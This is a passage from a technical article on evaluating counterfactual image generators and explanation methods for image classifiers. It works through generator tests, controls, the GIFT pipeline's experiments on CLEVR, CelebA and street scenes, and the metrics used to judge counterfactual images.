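An investigator who has the matrix could use it to correct the estimate. In the glasses example, the measured effect is 0.14, the edit adds grey hair in 30% of images, and a separate test puts the effect of grey hair at 0.40. The corrected effect is

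0.14 − 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.02.

If the grey-hair edit also changes other concepts, its measured effect needs correcting too. With several concepts, the correction requires solving a system of equations, one for each edit, with coefficients from the matrix. Luo and colleagues had a matrix but did not use it to correct their sensitivity scores, and neither the FCFG nor the *Causal-Adapter* experiments test such a correction.

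The correction is sensitive to errors in the pseudo-oracle when the true effect is small. If the pseudo-oracle misses a third of the grey hair, the measured share will be 20% and the corrected effect will be 0.06, three times the true effect. If it overestimates the share as 40%, the corrected effect will be −0.02, which has the wrong sign. The correction also cannot remove the influence of a concept missing from the matrix, and it is only approximate if the classifier is not additive.

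Another option is to discard every pair in which the pseudo-oracle detects grey hair that the original photograph did not show. This avoids estimating the effect of grey hair but, like removing failed edits, it can change which people the average covers.

Both options also need enough images. If 30 of 100 edited faces turn grey, the standard error of that share is about 4.6 percentage points. Multiplying this by the grey-hair effect of 0.40 gives an uncertainty of 0.018 in the corrected estimate, which is almost as large as the effect of glasses.

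## How can the generator itself be tested?

To correct a measured effect for unintended changes, an investigator must know what the generator did to each picture, and can learn a good deal about this without the target classifier. *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) proposes three tests. They are based on three rules that David Galles, Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern, in work published in 1998, showed counterfactuals obey in every causal model. None of the tests requires a second real photograph of the same person. They treat the generator as a function G(x, c, c\*), where x is the original image, c lists its concept values and c\* lists the values the investigator requests.

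### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

The composition test requests an edit that changes nothing. For a face without glasses, the investigator asks for the same face without glasses and measures how far the result is from the original:

composition = d(x, G(x, c, c)).

Monteiro and colleagues define the distance d as the average absolute difference between pixel values. If the generator returns 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 for three pixels with the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the distance is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.07. A perfect generator scores 0. Applying the empty edit repeatedly, each time to the previous output, makes slight damage easier to see.

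Effectiveness measures whether the concept took its new value. A pseudo-oracle Pₖ reads the value of concept k from each edited image, and the score is the share of the N edits with the requested value:

effectiveness = (1/N) Σ 1[Pₖ(G(xᵢ, cᵢ, cᵢ\*)) = cᵢₖ\*].

If the generator adds glasses to 200 faces and the pseudo-oracle finds glasses on 180 of them, the score is 90%. For a continuous concept such as hue, the score is the average error instead. Monteiro and colleagues measure every concept after every edit, so they also notice when changing one concept shifts another.

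The reversibility test makes an edit, undoes it, and compares the result with the original:

reversibility = d(x, G(G(x, c, c\*), c\*, c)).

If a generator adds glasses to a face and reshapes the eyebrows to fit the frame, it should restore the original eyebrows when it removes the glasses. If it doesn't, the distance between the original image and the final one increases.

Some edits cannot be undone even in principle. Dark sunglasses hide the eyes, so a picture with sunglasses is consistent with many eye colours, and a correct generator that removes them may well produce a different colour from the original. A generator could also pass a reversal test by leaving a faint trace of the original eyes in the lenses, and a classifier might respond to that trace. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that for most real images it is hard to know whether perfect reversal is possible.

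### The score for doing nothing

The first experiment used handwritten digits in random hues, measured from 0 to 1, and compared ordinary generators with two deliberately bad ones. Lower is better in every column except the third, which gives the share of correct digits.

| Generator | Composition | Correct digit after a digit edit | Hue error after a hue edit (points) | Reversibility of a digit edit |
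|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns its input | 0.00 | 10.5% | 33.0 | 0.00 |
| VAE decoder fed with random numbers | 19.04 | 97.1% | 1.3 | 19.04 |
| Complete VAE | 5.98 | 98.7% | 1.3 | 7.67 |
| GAN | 4.92 | 94.3% | 1.6 | 9.22 |

A generator that returns its input unchanged gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility. Its failure shows only in its effectiveness scores, which are close to chance. A randomly requested digit matches the original about one time in ten, and two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average. The decoder in the second row does draw the requested digit in the requested hue, but it ignores the original handwriting.

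The complete VAE also gradually shows this fault when the empty edit is repeated. After ten empty edits, the distance between its output and the original had grown from 5.98 to 17.36, nearly the distance of a random drawing from the original.

A generator can fail by returning an image unchanged when given a new label. Wu, McConnell and Iriondo (2024), in *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference*, point out that many generators learn only to rebuild each training image from its code and its own label. If the code is large enough to hold the whole image, the network can do this without using the label, and it will then ignore a new label too. Their training procedure therefore also makes an edited version of each training image. A second network compares this version with real images that have the new label, and the encoder has to recover the same code from it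 as from the original.

Monteiro and colleagues found a milder form of the problem when editing smiles in small CelebA-HQ portraits. Their generator, a more complex VAE, splits the code into 42 parts, and they could take all or only some of these from the original photograph. With all 42, composition was good (3.66), but effectiveness was only 0.848, where 1 is perfect. With 8, effectiveness rose to 0.933, but composition worsened to 20.89. Anyone estimating the average effect of smiling must therefore accept either more failed edits or pictures that differ more from the original. Failed edits shrink the estimated effect, as wrong concept labels do.

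Good composition is also easier to achieve on some data than on others. In 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated scenes, six labelled concepts determine every pixel. The VAE scored 1.62 on this set after both one and ten empty edits, because it could redraw the scene from the labels alone. Images of faces contain far more than any list of labels can describe, so a score like this is little evidence of how the same design would handle them.

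### Pseudo-oracles with the generator's bias

The reliability of the effectiveness score depends on the accuracy of the pseudo-oracle, which is usually trained on the same photographs as the generator. If people with glasses in those photographs often have grey hair, the pseudo-oracle may use grey hair to detect glasses. A generator that adds both would then get a high score.

Monteiro and colleagues could measure this error because they controlled the colours. In a second set of images, each digit had its own typical hue and never appeared in very different hues. They trained three VAEs on this biased set and judged the results twice, once with pseudo-oracles trained on randomly coloured digits and once with pseudo-oracles trained on the biased set.

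| VAE | Correct digit, unbiased pseudo-oracle | Correct digit, biased pseudo-oracle | Hue error after a digit edit, unbiased pseudo-oracle (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97.1% | 53.8% | 10.7 |
| B | 98.9% | 48.3% | 10.4 |
| C | 94.7% | 57.7% | 14.2 |

The biased pseudo-oracle reversed the order. VAE C changed the hue most when it was supposed to change only the digit, yet it received the highest score, probably because the new hue made the pseudo-oracle more likely to predict the new digit. The biased scores for A and C varied by 8 to 10 points between training runs, so the reversal could be due to chance. Monteiro and colleagues found that, across all their generators and measures, biased pseudo-oracles changed a generator's rank by less than one place on average. The scores were still far too low, and an investigator who relied on them would have thought that half the edits had failed.

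Resampling the training data so that every digit appears equally often with every range of hues can reduce the bias, but it requires at least a few examples of each combination. In a third set, 1% of the digits had random hues. A pseudo-oracle trained on this set without resampling classified 90.7% of digits correctly. Resampling raised this to 96.7%, compared with 99.2% for one trained on unbiased data. Resampling also improved the generators. For the VAE with the same design as A, it reduced the average hue error after a digit edit from 8.5 to 2.3 points.

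With known error rates, the investigator can also correct the score. Suppose a pseudo-oracle detects 90% of real glasses and wrongly sees glasses on 5% of bare faces. If it finds glasses on 86% of the edited faces, the true share s satisfies

0.90 · s + 0.05 · (1 − s) = 0.86,

which gives s ≈ 95%. This assumes that the pseudo-oracle makes the same errors on generated faces as on photographs, which someone can check by labelling a sample of the generated faces by hand.

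### Different generators, same data

Two generators can pass all three tests perfectly and still disagree about what a particular face would look like with glasses, because the training data contains each face only once, either with glasses or without. The data doesn't show which photographs from the two groups belong together. A generator supplies that pairing, and many pairings fit the same data.

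*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) gives a numerical example, adapted here to glasses. Let x be the darkness of the area around the eyes, spread evenly between 0 and 1 for faces without glasses and between 1 and 2 for faces with them. One generator adds glasses by the rule x + 1, another by the rule 2 − x. Both turn the distribution for faces without glasses into exactly the distribution for faces with glasses. Both also return x when asked to change nothing, always produce a value between 1 and 2 when they add glasses, and restore the original x when they undo the edit.

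Now suppose a classifier's p(old) is x/2.

| | Rule x + 1 | Rule 2 − x |
|---|---|---|
| A face with x = 0.8 becomes | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Individual effect for this face | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| Average effect over all faces | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Average effect over faces with x above 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.25 |

The average effect over all faces is the same however the photographs are paired, because it equals the mean score of one pile minus the mean score of the other. If the people in the two piles differ in other ways, confounding can make this average wrong too. Individual effects depend on the pairing, and so do averages over a selected group, such as the faces the classifier gets wrong.

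A counterfactual is identifiable if every model that fits the data gives the same answer. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues warn that good scores on the three tests do not establish identifiability and are not evidence that a generator's counterfactuals are causally valid. Identifiability needs an additional assumption. In the example, it is enough to assume that glasses preserve rank, so that the face with the darkest eyes without glasses also has the darkest eyes with them. This assumption rules out 2 − x, which reverses the order.

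Images have thousands of pixel values and no single order, so De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues extend the idea with optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another with the least total squared movement. Under their conditions, which include no hidden common cause of the concepts and the image, exactly one such mapping exists, and it preserves rank in a generalised sense. They train a generator to approximate this mapping by matching random noise with training images. They must match within groups of images that share the same concept values, because otherwise the noise comes to contain information about the concepts.

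The generator can be tested on ellipses, where the correct answer is known. In one such test, the model was given one point on an ellipse and its angle, and had to predict the points at all other angles. The best model had an average error of 0.76%, compared with 607% for a model from earlier work.

On chest X-rays, where no ground truth exists, their generator scored much better than an older one for several concepts. When the edit set the patient's race, for example, a pseudo-oracle's AUC for race differed by 0.05 points from its value on real X-rays, compared with 8.64 points for the older generator. They repeat that such improvements do not imply causal validity. The photographs cannot confirm the rank assumption either. If glasses frames brightened the darkest eyes most, a rank-preserving generator would be wrong about many faces but still match both sets of photographs.

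### Positive and null controls

Goyal and colleagues test the generator and classifier together, using concepts whose effect they can predict. Their positive control uses the class label as the concept. On Colored-MNIST, they turn each digit into other digits and measure the average change in the classifier's ten probabilities.

The highest possible result is 0.2, as it was for colour, and Goyal and colleagues measured 0.152, or 76% of that maximum. The generator may not be the cause of the shortfall, because classifiers trained on these digits also respond to colour and may be undecided about a 7 in the typical colour of a 3. It is also unclear whether the figure tests the generator at all, because the paper presents it as a test of the VAE but labels it "GT-CaCE", its name for effects measured without a VAE.

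The null control added a dummy concept to a random half of the images, independently of the digit, so the concept gave the classifier no information about the digit. The measured effect was 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero because it is within the range of the VAE's errors for colour on the same digits.

Goyal and colleagues stress that an estimate can pass a control and still be wrong, although failing one suggests that it is substantially wrong. They report the controls only for the coloured digits, where the VAE's estimates were close to the truth. On the bars, where EncDec-CaCE was often far too low, it might well have passed the positive control, because that control would have tested the VAE's ability to turn a bar, not to recolour one.

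The dummy concept is also an easy case because it occurs equally often with every other concept, so the generator has no correlation to learn. A harder null control for glasses would use a simple classifier that receives only the hair region of the image. Glasses cannot affect its output, so any measured effect must come from changes the generator made to the hair.

### Comparing with a regenerated original

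Passing a photograph through a generator can change the classifier's score even if no concept changes. The null-edit control removes this error by comparing the edited image with the result of an empty edit:

individual effect = f(G(x, c, c\*)) − f(G(x, c, c)).

Suppose a photograph of a face without glasses scores 0.30 for "old". The score is 0.36 after an empty edit and 0.44 after the generator adds glasses. Comparing the image with glasses to the photograph gives an effect of 0.14, but 0.06 of this comes from regeneration, which leaves 0.08 for the glasses.

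Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, make the same comparison for a different purpose. They measure how well an edit preserves a person's identity by comparing the edited image with the empty edit rather than with the photograph.

The 0.06 is also worth reporting because, averaged over many faces, it gives a composition score in the classifier's units. Pixel distance cannot replace this score because a generator may blur a background that the classifier ignores, or add a faint pattern that hardly changes the pixels but changes the classifier's score a lot.

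Both edits must use the same settings, including the guidance scale. An empty edit is hard to define for a text-guided editor, because the editor may return the file unchanged if told to change nothing.

The control removes only damage that both images share. It doesn't remove a seam around the new glasses or correct an incomplete edit, so it probably would not have fixed EncDec-CaCE's failure on the bars.

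### Counterfactual images without a generator

Even a well-tested generator is open to the objection that it explains one black box with another. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, argue that when a generated image flips a decision, it can be hard to tell whether the image reflects the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's idea of a normal picture, or a fault in the search. Their own method has no generator. It changes medical images that a classifier labels healthy until the classifier labels them diseased:

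1. In advance, a program called ReX covers parts of each image that the classifier labels diseased, usually with black. It looks for a small set of pixels that is enough for the label when everything else is covered. A stricter version also requires the label to disappear when only these pixels are covered.
2. For a new image labelled healthy, the method picks the most similar diseased image and takes the pixel values from its stored set.
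3. It places a small rectangle on the new image, at the centre of the stored set's position or wherever a clinician chooses.
4. It moves each pixel in the rectangle towards the nearest of the stored values, a little further each time, and runs the classifier after every step.
5. If the label does not change before the image has moved too far from the original, it tries a larger rectangle. After a flip it smooths the outline.

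The method resembles region swapping, but it takes its new content from pixels already known to be sufficient for the other label.

Kelly and colleagues tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, and counted a flip only if the new image stayed within a set distance of the original. At fairly tight limits, the stricter version flipped 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin images, more than a GAN and a diffusion model did. When larger changes were allowed, the GAN and the diffusion model flipped more of the skin images than it did. The GAN's images also looked much more like one another than the originals did, which suggests that it had learned one transformation and applied it to every image. However, the distance limit favours a method that searches for small changes, while the GAN and the diffusion model are designed to produce convincing images of disease.

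The method copies pixel values but not their arrangement, so the altered patch may not look like a tumour. Kelly and colleagues accept this, because a meaningless patch that makes a classifier classify a scan as showing a tumour reveals a weakness in the classifier. But as with adversarial examples, the reader cannot recognise why the classification changed. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful. The results also depend on the variety of the stored images, and the method works only from "healthy" to "diseased", since ReX has no tumour to locate in a healthy scan.

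Filling a rectangle with borrowed pixel values also cannot set a named concept, so it gives no average treatment effect. It cannot make a face forty years older, for example, so an investigator who wants to measure the effect of age still needs a generator.

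## How is a stated explanation tested from start to finish?

Once investigators know a generator's faults, they can use it to test a general statement about a classifier, such as "glasses make it more likely to classify a person as old". Such statements can sound right and still be wrong. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) points out that when models explain their own answers about images, their fluent explanations may not reflect what caused the answers.

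GIFT, the system built by Zablocki and colleagues, both finds such statements and tests them. It searches for flips to get ideas about what the classifier uses, then measures average effects to check the ideas. It has five steps:

1. A search makes about 100 or more counterfactual pairs, each consisting of an image and an edited version that gets the other class.
2. A captioning model describes in words how the two images in each pair differ.
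3. A language model reads all the descriptions, along with the direction of each flip, and lists the factors that recur. It sees the classes only as 0 and 1, so it cannot guess from their names what the classifier ought to use.
4. A model that answers questions about pictures decides which of about 200 images show each proposed concept. A correlation score can remove weak candidates. For the others, an image editor adds or removes the concept, and the changes in the classifier's decisions give the CaCE and PNS.
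5. A person combines or rewrites the best candidates and puts them through step 4 again.

A single pair is rarely conclusive, as the example of the red ball that turned brown showed, but the third step can compare many pairs to look for a rule that fits most of them.

### Where errors enter

The first three steps only produce candidate explanations. The fourth step can still give a wrong candidate a low score, but no later step recovers a true rule that the first three missed unless a person thinks of it.

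The search in step 1 can miss features that its generator cannot change. Zablocki and colleagues note that ACE, which they used for faces, cannot test whether the position of an object matters. The search can also change too much at once. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues argue that one cannot draw explicit conclusions about what changed the decision unless the method confines the edit to one region.

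Captions also add noise. For one pair of street scenes, the description listed more vehicles in the leftmost lane, but also a slightly brighter building and a change in the lighting. Zablocki and colleagues used a general-purpose captioning model for faces and streets, and it sometimes described changes that were not there. For computer-generated scenes, they used a specialised model that made few mistakes but could not describe changes in shape or size, so they tested only rules about colour and material on those scenes.

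Mistakes in step 4 are more serious because they distort the score. Wrong judgements about whether a concept is present and failed edits both pull the score towards zero, while an edit that also changes something else can raise it.

### The correlation filter

Editing images takes longer than asking questions about them, so GIFT first checks whether a concept and the classifier's decisions tend to occur together. The score, which Zablocki and colleagues call directed information, is

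DI(c, y) = I(c; y) / H(c).

H(c) is the entropy of the concept, which measures how uncertain someone would be about whether a random image shows it. I(c; y) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the classifier's decision reduces that uncertainty. The score is 0 if the decision reveals nothing about the concept and 1 if it reveals everything. These three concepts are invented, with 100 images in each class:

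| Concept appears in | H(c), in bits | I(c; y), in bits | Correlation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 images of class 1, 10 of class 0 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 53% |
| 60 images of class 1, 20 of class 0 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 13% |
| 10 images of class 1, none of class 0 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 18% |

For faces and street scenes, Zablocki and colleagues set the cut-off at 15%. At that level, the second concept would fail even though it is three times as common in class 1 as in class 0, while the third would pass because dividing by H(c) favours rare concepts.

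The filter uses observed correlations, so confounding can let a concept with no effect pass. It can also make a concept with a real effect fail, if other features of the same images push the classifier the other way. Grey hair failed the filter for the age classifier with a correlation score of 12.3%, so the February 2025 revision of the preprint by Zablocki and colleagues gives no causal scores for it. In the first version, from November 2024, grey hair had a higher CaCE (4.5%) than neck wrinkles, which passed the filter with a score of 28.1%.

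### Twelve hidden rules

The first experiment used CLEVR, computer-generated scenes of simple objects, because the correct explanation for each classifier was known. Zablocki and colleagues trained two types of network to recognise each of six rules, such as "the image contains a cyan object", which gave 12 classifiers. The classifiers were 96.3% to 99.3% accurate on validation images. GIFT received no information about the rules. A trial counted as a success if the true rule ranked first by both CaCE and PNS.

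It succeeded for 11 of the 12 classifiers, according to the paper's February 2025 revision, which came before its 2026 publication in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The table gives the true rule's scores and the CaCE of its strongest competitor.

| True rule | Network | Correlation score | CaCE | Strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyan object | ResNet | 96.8% | 62.2% | Cyan metal object, 50.9% |
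| Purple object | ResNet | 92.9% | 71.2% | None |
| Metal object | ResNet | 88.9% | 24.2% | Red object, 8.6% |
| Rubber object | ResNet | 66.5% | 29.8% | None |
| Yellow rubber object | ResNet | 44.3% | 67.2% | Small yellow rubber sphere, 57.6% |
| Red metal object | ResNet | 65.5% | 61.6%, after combination by hand | Red object, 42.9% |
| Cyan object | ViT | 92.9% | 63.1% | Cyan sphere, 50.5% |
| Purple object | ViT | 92.9% | 70.2% | Purple cylinder, 53.0% |
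| Metal object | ViT | 83.4% | 37.4% | Red metal object, 36.4% |
| Rubber object | ViT | 62.0% | 30.8% | Blue object, 8.6% |
| Yellow rubber object | ViT | 51.2% | 71.7% | Yellow object, 49.0% |
| Red metal object | ViT | 63.2% | 70.7% | Red object, 43.4% |

In the one failure, the language model proposed "red object" (CaCE 42.9%) and "metal object" (11.6%) separately. Zablocki and colleagues then combined them by hand into "red metal object", which had a CaCE of 61.6%. For the other network trained on the same rule, the language model proposed six candidates, and the correct one ranked first. The fourth step therefore ranked the true rule first whenever it was among the candidates.

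This test is less demanding than it seems. For two of the 11 successes, the true rule was the only candidate. For the other nine, the true rule had the highest correlation score, so GIFT would have ranked the same rules first without editing any images. Colours and materials probably occur together largely by chance in these scenes, so there is little confounding for the edits to remove.

### Why a true rule can score 24%

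If a classifier follows a rule exactly, adding the concept should flip every image in class 0 and removing it should flip every image in class 1, for a CaCE of 100%. With equal numbers of images in the two classes and no mistakes about which images show the concept,

CaCE = (a + r) / 2,

where a is the share of additions that succeed and r is the share of removals that succeed. If 90% of additions and 35% of removals succeed, a perfectly true rule scores 62.5%.

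To add an object, the system looks for an empty patch of background and uses Stable Diffusion to paint the object there. The object may come out in the wrong colour or material. To remove a concept, a detection model draws a box around each matching object and Stable Diffusion fills the boxes with background. A single overlooked object is enough to keep the image in class 1. If the detector has an independent 80% chance of finding each object, it finds all the matching objects in a scene with four only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time.

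A scene can contain up to ten objects. Several of them are likely to be metal, while usually only one or two are cyan, which probably explains why "metal object" and "rubber object" scored so much lower than the rules that name a colour.

The correlation scores help distinguish failed edits from wrong judgements about what an image shows. If the question-answering model and the classifier disagree on a share e of the images, spread evenly over both classes, the true rule scores 1 − H(e), where H(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. The score of 88.9% for "metal object" corresponds to disagreement on only about 1.5% of images, so wrong judgements cannot explain the CaCE of 24.2%, and failed edits are the likely cause. The score of 44.3% for "yellow rubber object" corresponds to disagreement on about 13% of images. That is far more than the classifier's error rate, so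 the question-answering model must have misjudged many images.

A rule that the classifier follows almost perfectly can have a CaCE of 24%, while a rule that is only half right can have a CaCE of 43%. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same classifier and the concepts are about equally easy to edit.

Failed removals also make it harder to reject rules that are too narrow. Adding a red metal object to a scene also adds a metal object, so successful additions count equally for the rules "metal object" and "red metal object". Only removals can distinguish them, because removing the red metal object doesn't change the classifier's output if a green metal object remains. For the second "metal object" classifier, the true rule scored 37.4% and "red metal object" scored 36.4%, a difference of about two images.

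### Wrinkles, hairlines and glasses

The second experiment used the CelebA age classifier. The language model proposed 27 concepts associated with "old", ranging from wrinkles to a low camera angle. Six passed the correlation filter:

| Concept | CaCE | PNS | Correlation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 11.5% | 16.0% | 16.5% |
| Forehead wrinkles | 6.5% | 7.0% | 26.4% |
| Wrinkles around the eyes | 6.5% | 7.0% | 20.7% |
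| Neck wrinkles | 3.0% | 3.5% | 28.1% |
| Drooping eyelids | 2.5% | 4.0% | 15.4% |
| Receding hairline | 2.0% | 5.0% | 29.9% |

Here the edits ranked the attributes differently than correlation did. A receding hairline had the highest correlation with "old" but the smallest CaCE, while glasses ranked fifth by correlation and had the largest CaCE. With a cut-off of 17% instead of 15%, the filter would have removed glasses before anyone tested them. Zablocki and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned to use glasses because they correlate with the label "old" in its training data.

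They take the other concepts' low scores as a sign that the classifier does not rely too heavily on any single feature. But failed edits would also produce low scores, and a hairline may be harder to change than a pair of glasses. If only 40% of edits succeeded, a true effect of 5 percentage points would be measured as 2. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody knows the true effects for faces. Checking how many edited faces show the new hairline would help, preferably with a different model from the one that sorted the original images.

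The estimates are also unstable. In the November 2024 version of the paper by Zablocki and colleagues, the CaCE was 6.5% for a receding hairline, more than three times the later figure, and 5.5% for drooping eyelids, more than twice the later figure. The estimate for glasses changed only from 10.5% to 11.5%.

### Concepts in combination

In the fifth step, Zablocki and colleagues selected the four concepts with a PNS of at least 5% and edited several of them at once. If the concepts acted independently on the decision, the effect of a combination would be close to the sum of the separate effects. The sums differ between the two versions of the preprint, but the combined effects are the same.

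| Combination | Sum of separate CaCEs, 2024 | Sum of separate CaCEs, 2025 | CaCE of combination | PNS of combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hairline and forehead wrinkles | 15.0% | 8.5% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Glasses and wrinkles around eyes | 19.5% | 18.0% | 21.7% | 23.6% |
| Glasses and forehead wrinkles | 19.0% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 27.6% |
| Glasses and hairline | 17.0% | 13.5% | 24.6% | 25.4% |
| Glasses, hairline and forehead wrinkles | 25.5% | 20.0% | 26.0% | 27.1% |
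| Glasses and wrinkles on forehead and around eyes | 28.0% | 24.5% | 26.8% | 28.9% |

Editing several concepts clearly flips more decisions than editing one. It is less certain that the concepts reinforce one another. The best evidence is for glasses and a receding hairline, whose combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects by 11.1 points with the 2025 figures and 7.6 points with the 2024 figures. The standard error of this excess is about 5 points if the three estimates are independent. For the combination in the bottom row, the excess is 2.3 points with the 2025 figures and −1.2 points with the 2024 figures.

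The decision threshold alone can produce an excess, as in the earlier example of wrinkles and grey hair, so even a real excess does not necessarily mean that the classifier treats the two concepts as a unit.

Zablocki and colleagues' method of choosing combinations could also miss important ones. A concept that matters only in the presence of another may have a PNS close to zero on its own, so it would never be tested in combination with others. Testing every pair of the 27 proposed concepts would avoid the problem, but there are 351 pairs.

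### The car in the left lane

The third experiment tested whether GIFT could find a bias without prior information about it. The classifier predicts from a street photograph whether a car can turn right. Its developers had deliberately labelled training images that showed vehicles on the left as "cannot turn right", although a vehicle on the left does not prevent a right turn.

From about 150 counterfactual pairs, the language model proposed 13 concepts, including wet roads, pedestrians and a bright dashboard. Three went on to the editing stage:

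| Concept | CaCE | PNS |
|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 51% | 53% |
| Dense traffic in the left lane | 45% | 47% |
| Dense traffic close to the car | 27% | 29% |

GIFT found the planted bias, but a person still had to recognise it as a bias. The planted bias did not rank first, and the scores don't show that it is less legitimate than the other two explanations. "Dense traffic" may have scored higher because adding dense traffic usually puts vehicles in the left lane too. Adding the same number of vehicles to the middle lane alone would be a good control. The language model proposed traffic in the middle lane as an explanation, but its correlation score was only 0.3%, so it was not among the three.

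In the 2024 version, the three concepts in the table had correlation scores of 7.7%, 10.3% and 14.0%. With those scores, the filter's 15% cut-off stated in the 2025 revision would have removed all three, including the planted bias.

Zablocki and colleagues also left out parts of the system to see whether it would still find the bias:

- Without counterfactual images, they asked the language model to guess what biases such a classifier might have. It listed 15 possibilities, among them the weather, the day of the week and the driver's age or gender, but not vehicles in the left lane.
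- With a separate caption for each image instead of a description of the differences, the language model also missed the bias. It even concluded that traffic was denser in the images labelled "can turn right".
- With the counterfactual images alone, 35% of the participants in an earlier user study missed the bias.

Separate captions also did badly on CLEVR, leading to the true rule for only 4 of the 12 classifiers. A caption of a whole scene mentions many things that are the same in both images and may omit the one that changed. The number of pairs needed depends on the quality of the descriptions. Three pairs were usually enough on CLEVR, while the noisier descriptions of street scenes required at least 20.

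These comparisons are good evidence that describing differences helps. The evidence that GIFT finds unexpected biases is weaker, because it comes from one planted bias in one classifier.

### Rules that nobody proposed

A high rank shows only that a rule did better than the others on the list. If the classifier relies on something that the search cannot change, the captions cannot describe or the language model overlooks, the best remaining candidate will still rank first. In the CLEVR failure, "red object" ranked first with a respectable 42.9%, and that figure did not show that a better rule existed. Someone examining an unfamiliar classifier would not know what to look for, as the designers of this one did.

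Asking the language model for more candidates would help, since the fourth step can discard the bad ones. Zablocki and colleagues also tried to automate the fifth step by returning the scores to the language model so it could refine its rules, but their first results were unsatisfactory. They used language models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

### Explanations without image pairs

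*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) produces written explanations without counterfactual pairs, training data or labels. It adjusts the words of a prompt until a diffusion model produces images that strongly activate the classifier for a chosen class. A language model then uses these images to write a report on the patterns and biases behind the classifier's decisions. The researchers tested it on four datasets, including ImageNet and CelebA, and report that it explained classifiers better than existing methods.

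Such images show which combinations of features the classifier responds to, but not which features in a combination matter. Suppose the images for "old" all show grey-haired people with glasses in armchairs. The classifier may respond only to the hair, and the diffusion model may have added the armchairs because old people often sit in them in its training images. GIFT's pairs reduce this problem because most of the scene is the same in both images.

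GIFT starts from existing images and looks for small changes to them, so it may miss a feature that is rare in the investigator's collection. DEXTER does not depend on such a collection, so an investigator could take candidate concepts from DEXTER's report and test each with GIFT's fourth step. That step needs only a named concept, a set of images and an editor that can add and remove the concept.

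## By what standards are counterfactual explanations judged?

A hidden-rule test works only on a classifier in which someone has planted the rule. For other classifiers, researchers usually compare explanation methods by scoring the images the methods produce. Besides the flip rate, they report how close the images are to the originals, how realistic they look, how few features they change and how much they differ from one another. Researchers can calculate these scores automatically without knowing what the classifier responds to, which is convenient but also means that a misleading image can score well.

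### Closeness

The simplest measures of closeness compare pixel values:

L1 = Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

L2 = √( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² ).

Suppose one edit changes a single pixel value by 1, while another changes 100 values by 0.01 each. The L1 distance is 1 for both edits. The L2 distance is 1 for the first but only 0.1 for the second, so minimising L2 distance favours many faint changes, the kind that make an adversarial example.

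Pixel distances also differ from what people see. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel changes a great many values, yet hardly anyone would notice. LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity, therefore runs both images through a trained network and compares its internal activations:

LPIPS = Σₗ meanₚ ‖wₗ ∘ (aₗₚ(x′) − aₗₚ(x))‖².

Here aₗₚ stands for the activations in layer l at position p, scaled to a standard length. The weights wₗ come from people's judgements of which images look alike. A lower score means the images are more similar.

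An accurate explanation can score badly on all three measures. If a classifier relies on the background, an edit that reveals this has to change most of the picture. Bender and colleagues also object to seeking the smallest change for its own sake. When a face is on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", faint changes to unrelated pixels may flip the decision, but a clear change to the mouth would be easier to understand.

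### Realism

The usual measure of realism, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares two sets of images. A network turns every image into a list of numbers, and FID compares the means μ and covariances Σ of these lists:

FID = ‖μ − μ′‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½).

If the network gave only one number per image, FID would be the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. With means of 5.0 and 5.3 and standard deviations of 2.0 and 1.6, FID would be 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. A lower FID is better, and a generator that returns every photograph unchanged scores zero.

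Counterfactual images share most of their pixels with the originals, which gives small edits an advantage on FID. Jeanneret and colleagues introduced a variant called sFID to reduce this advantage. They split the photographs into two halves, edit one half and compare the results with the unedited photographs in the other.

An experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues shows that a method can score well by doing very little. Their system, Mirror-CFE, edited photographs of celebrities to open or close their mouths. They compared the complete system with a version that passed the photograph's detailed features to the generator unedited.

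| Version | Average L1 | LPIPS | FID | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features left unedited | 0.07 | 0.02 | 4.20 | 3% |
| Complete system | 0.08 | 0.05 | 8.97 | 94% |

The version that almost never flipped a decision was better on both measures of closeness and on realism.

FID also does not measure whether an image explains the classifier. Bender and colleagues argue that a poor-quality image that clearly shows which features a classifier uses is worth more than a beautiful one that does not.

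### Sparsity and diversity

An edit is sparse if it changes few features that people can name. Earlier comparisons of FiRe and MaskDiME counted how many facial attributes changed, a measure that Bender and colleagues trace to *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021). Bender and colleagues use a graded version. A separate network scores both images on a list of attributes, and Δ is the list of differences:

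sparsity = 1 − avg(|Δ|) / max(|Δ|).

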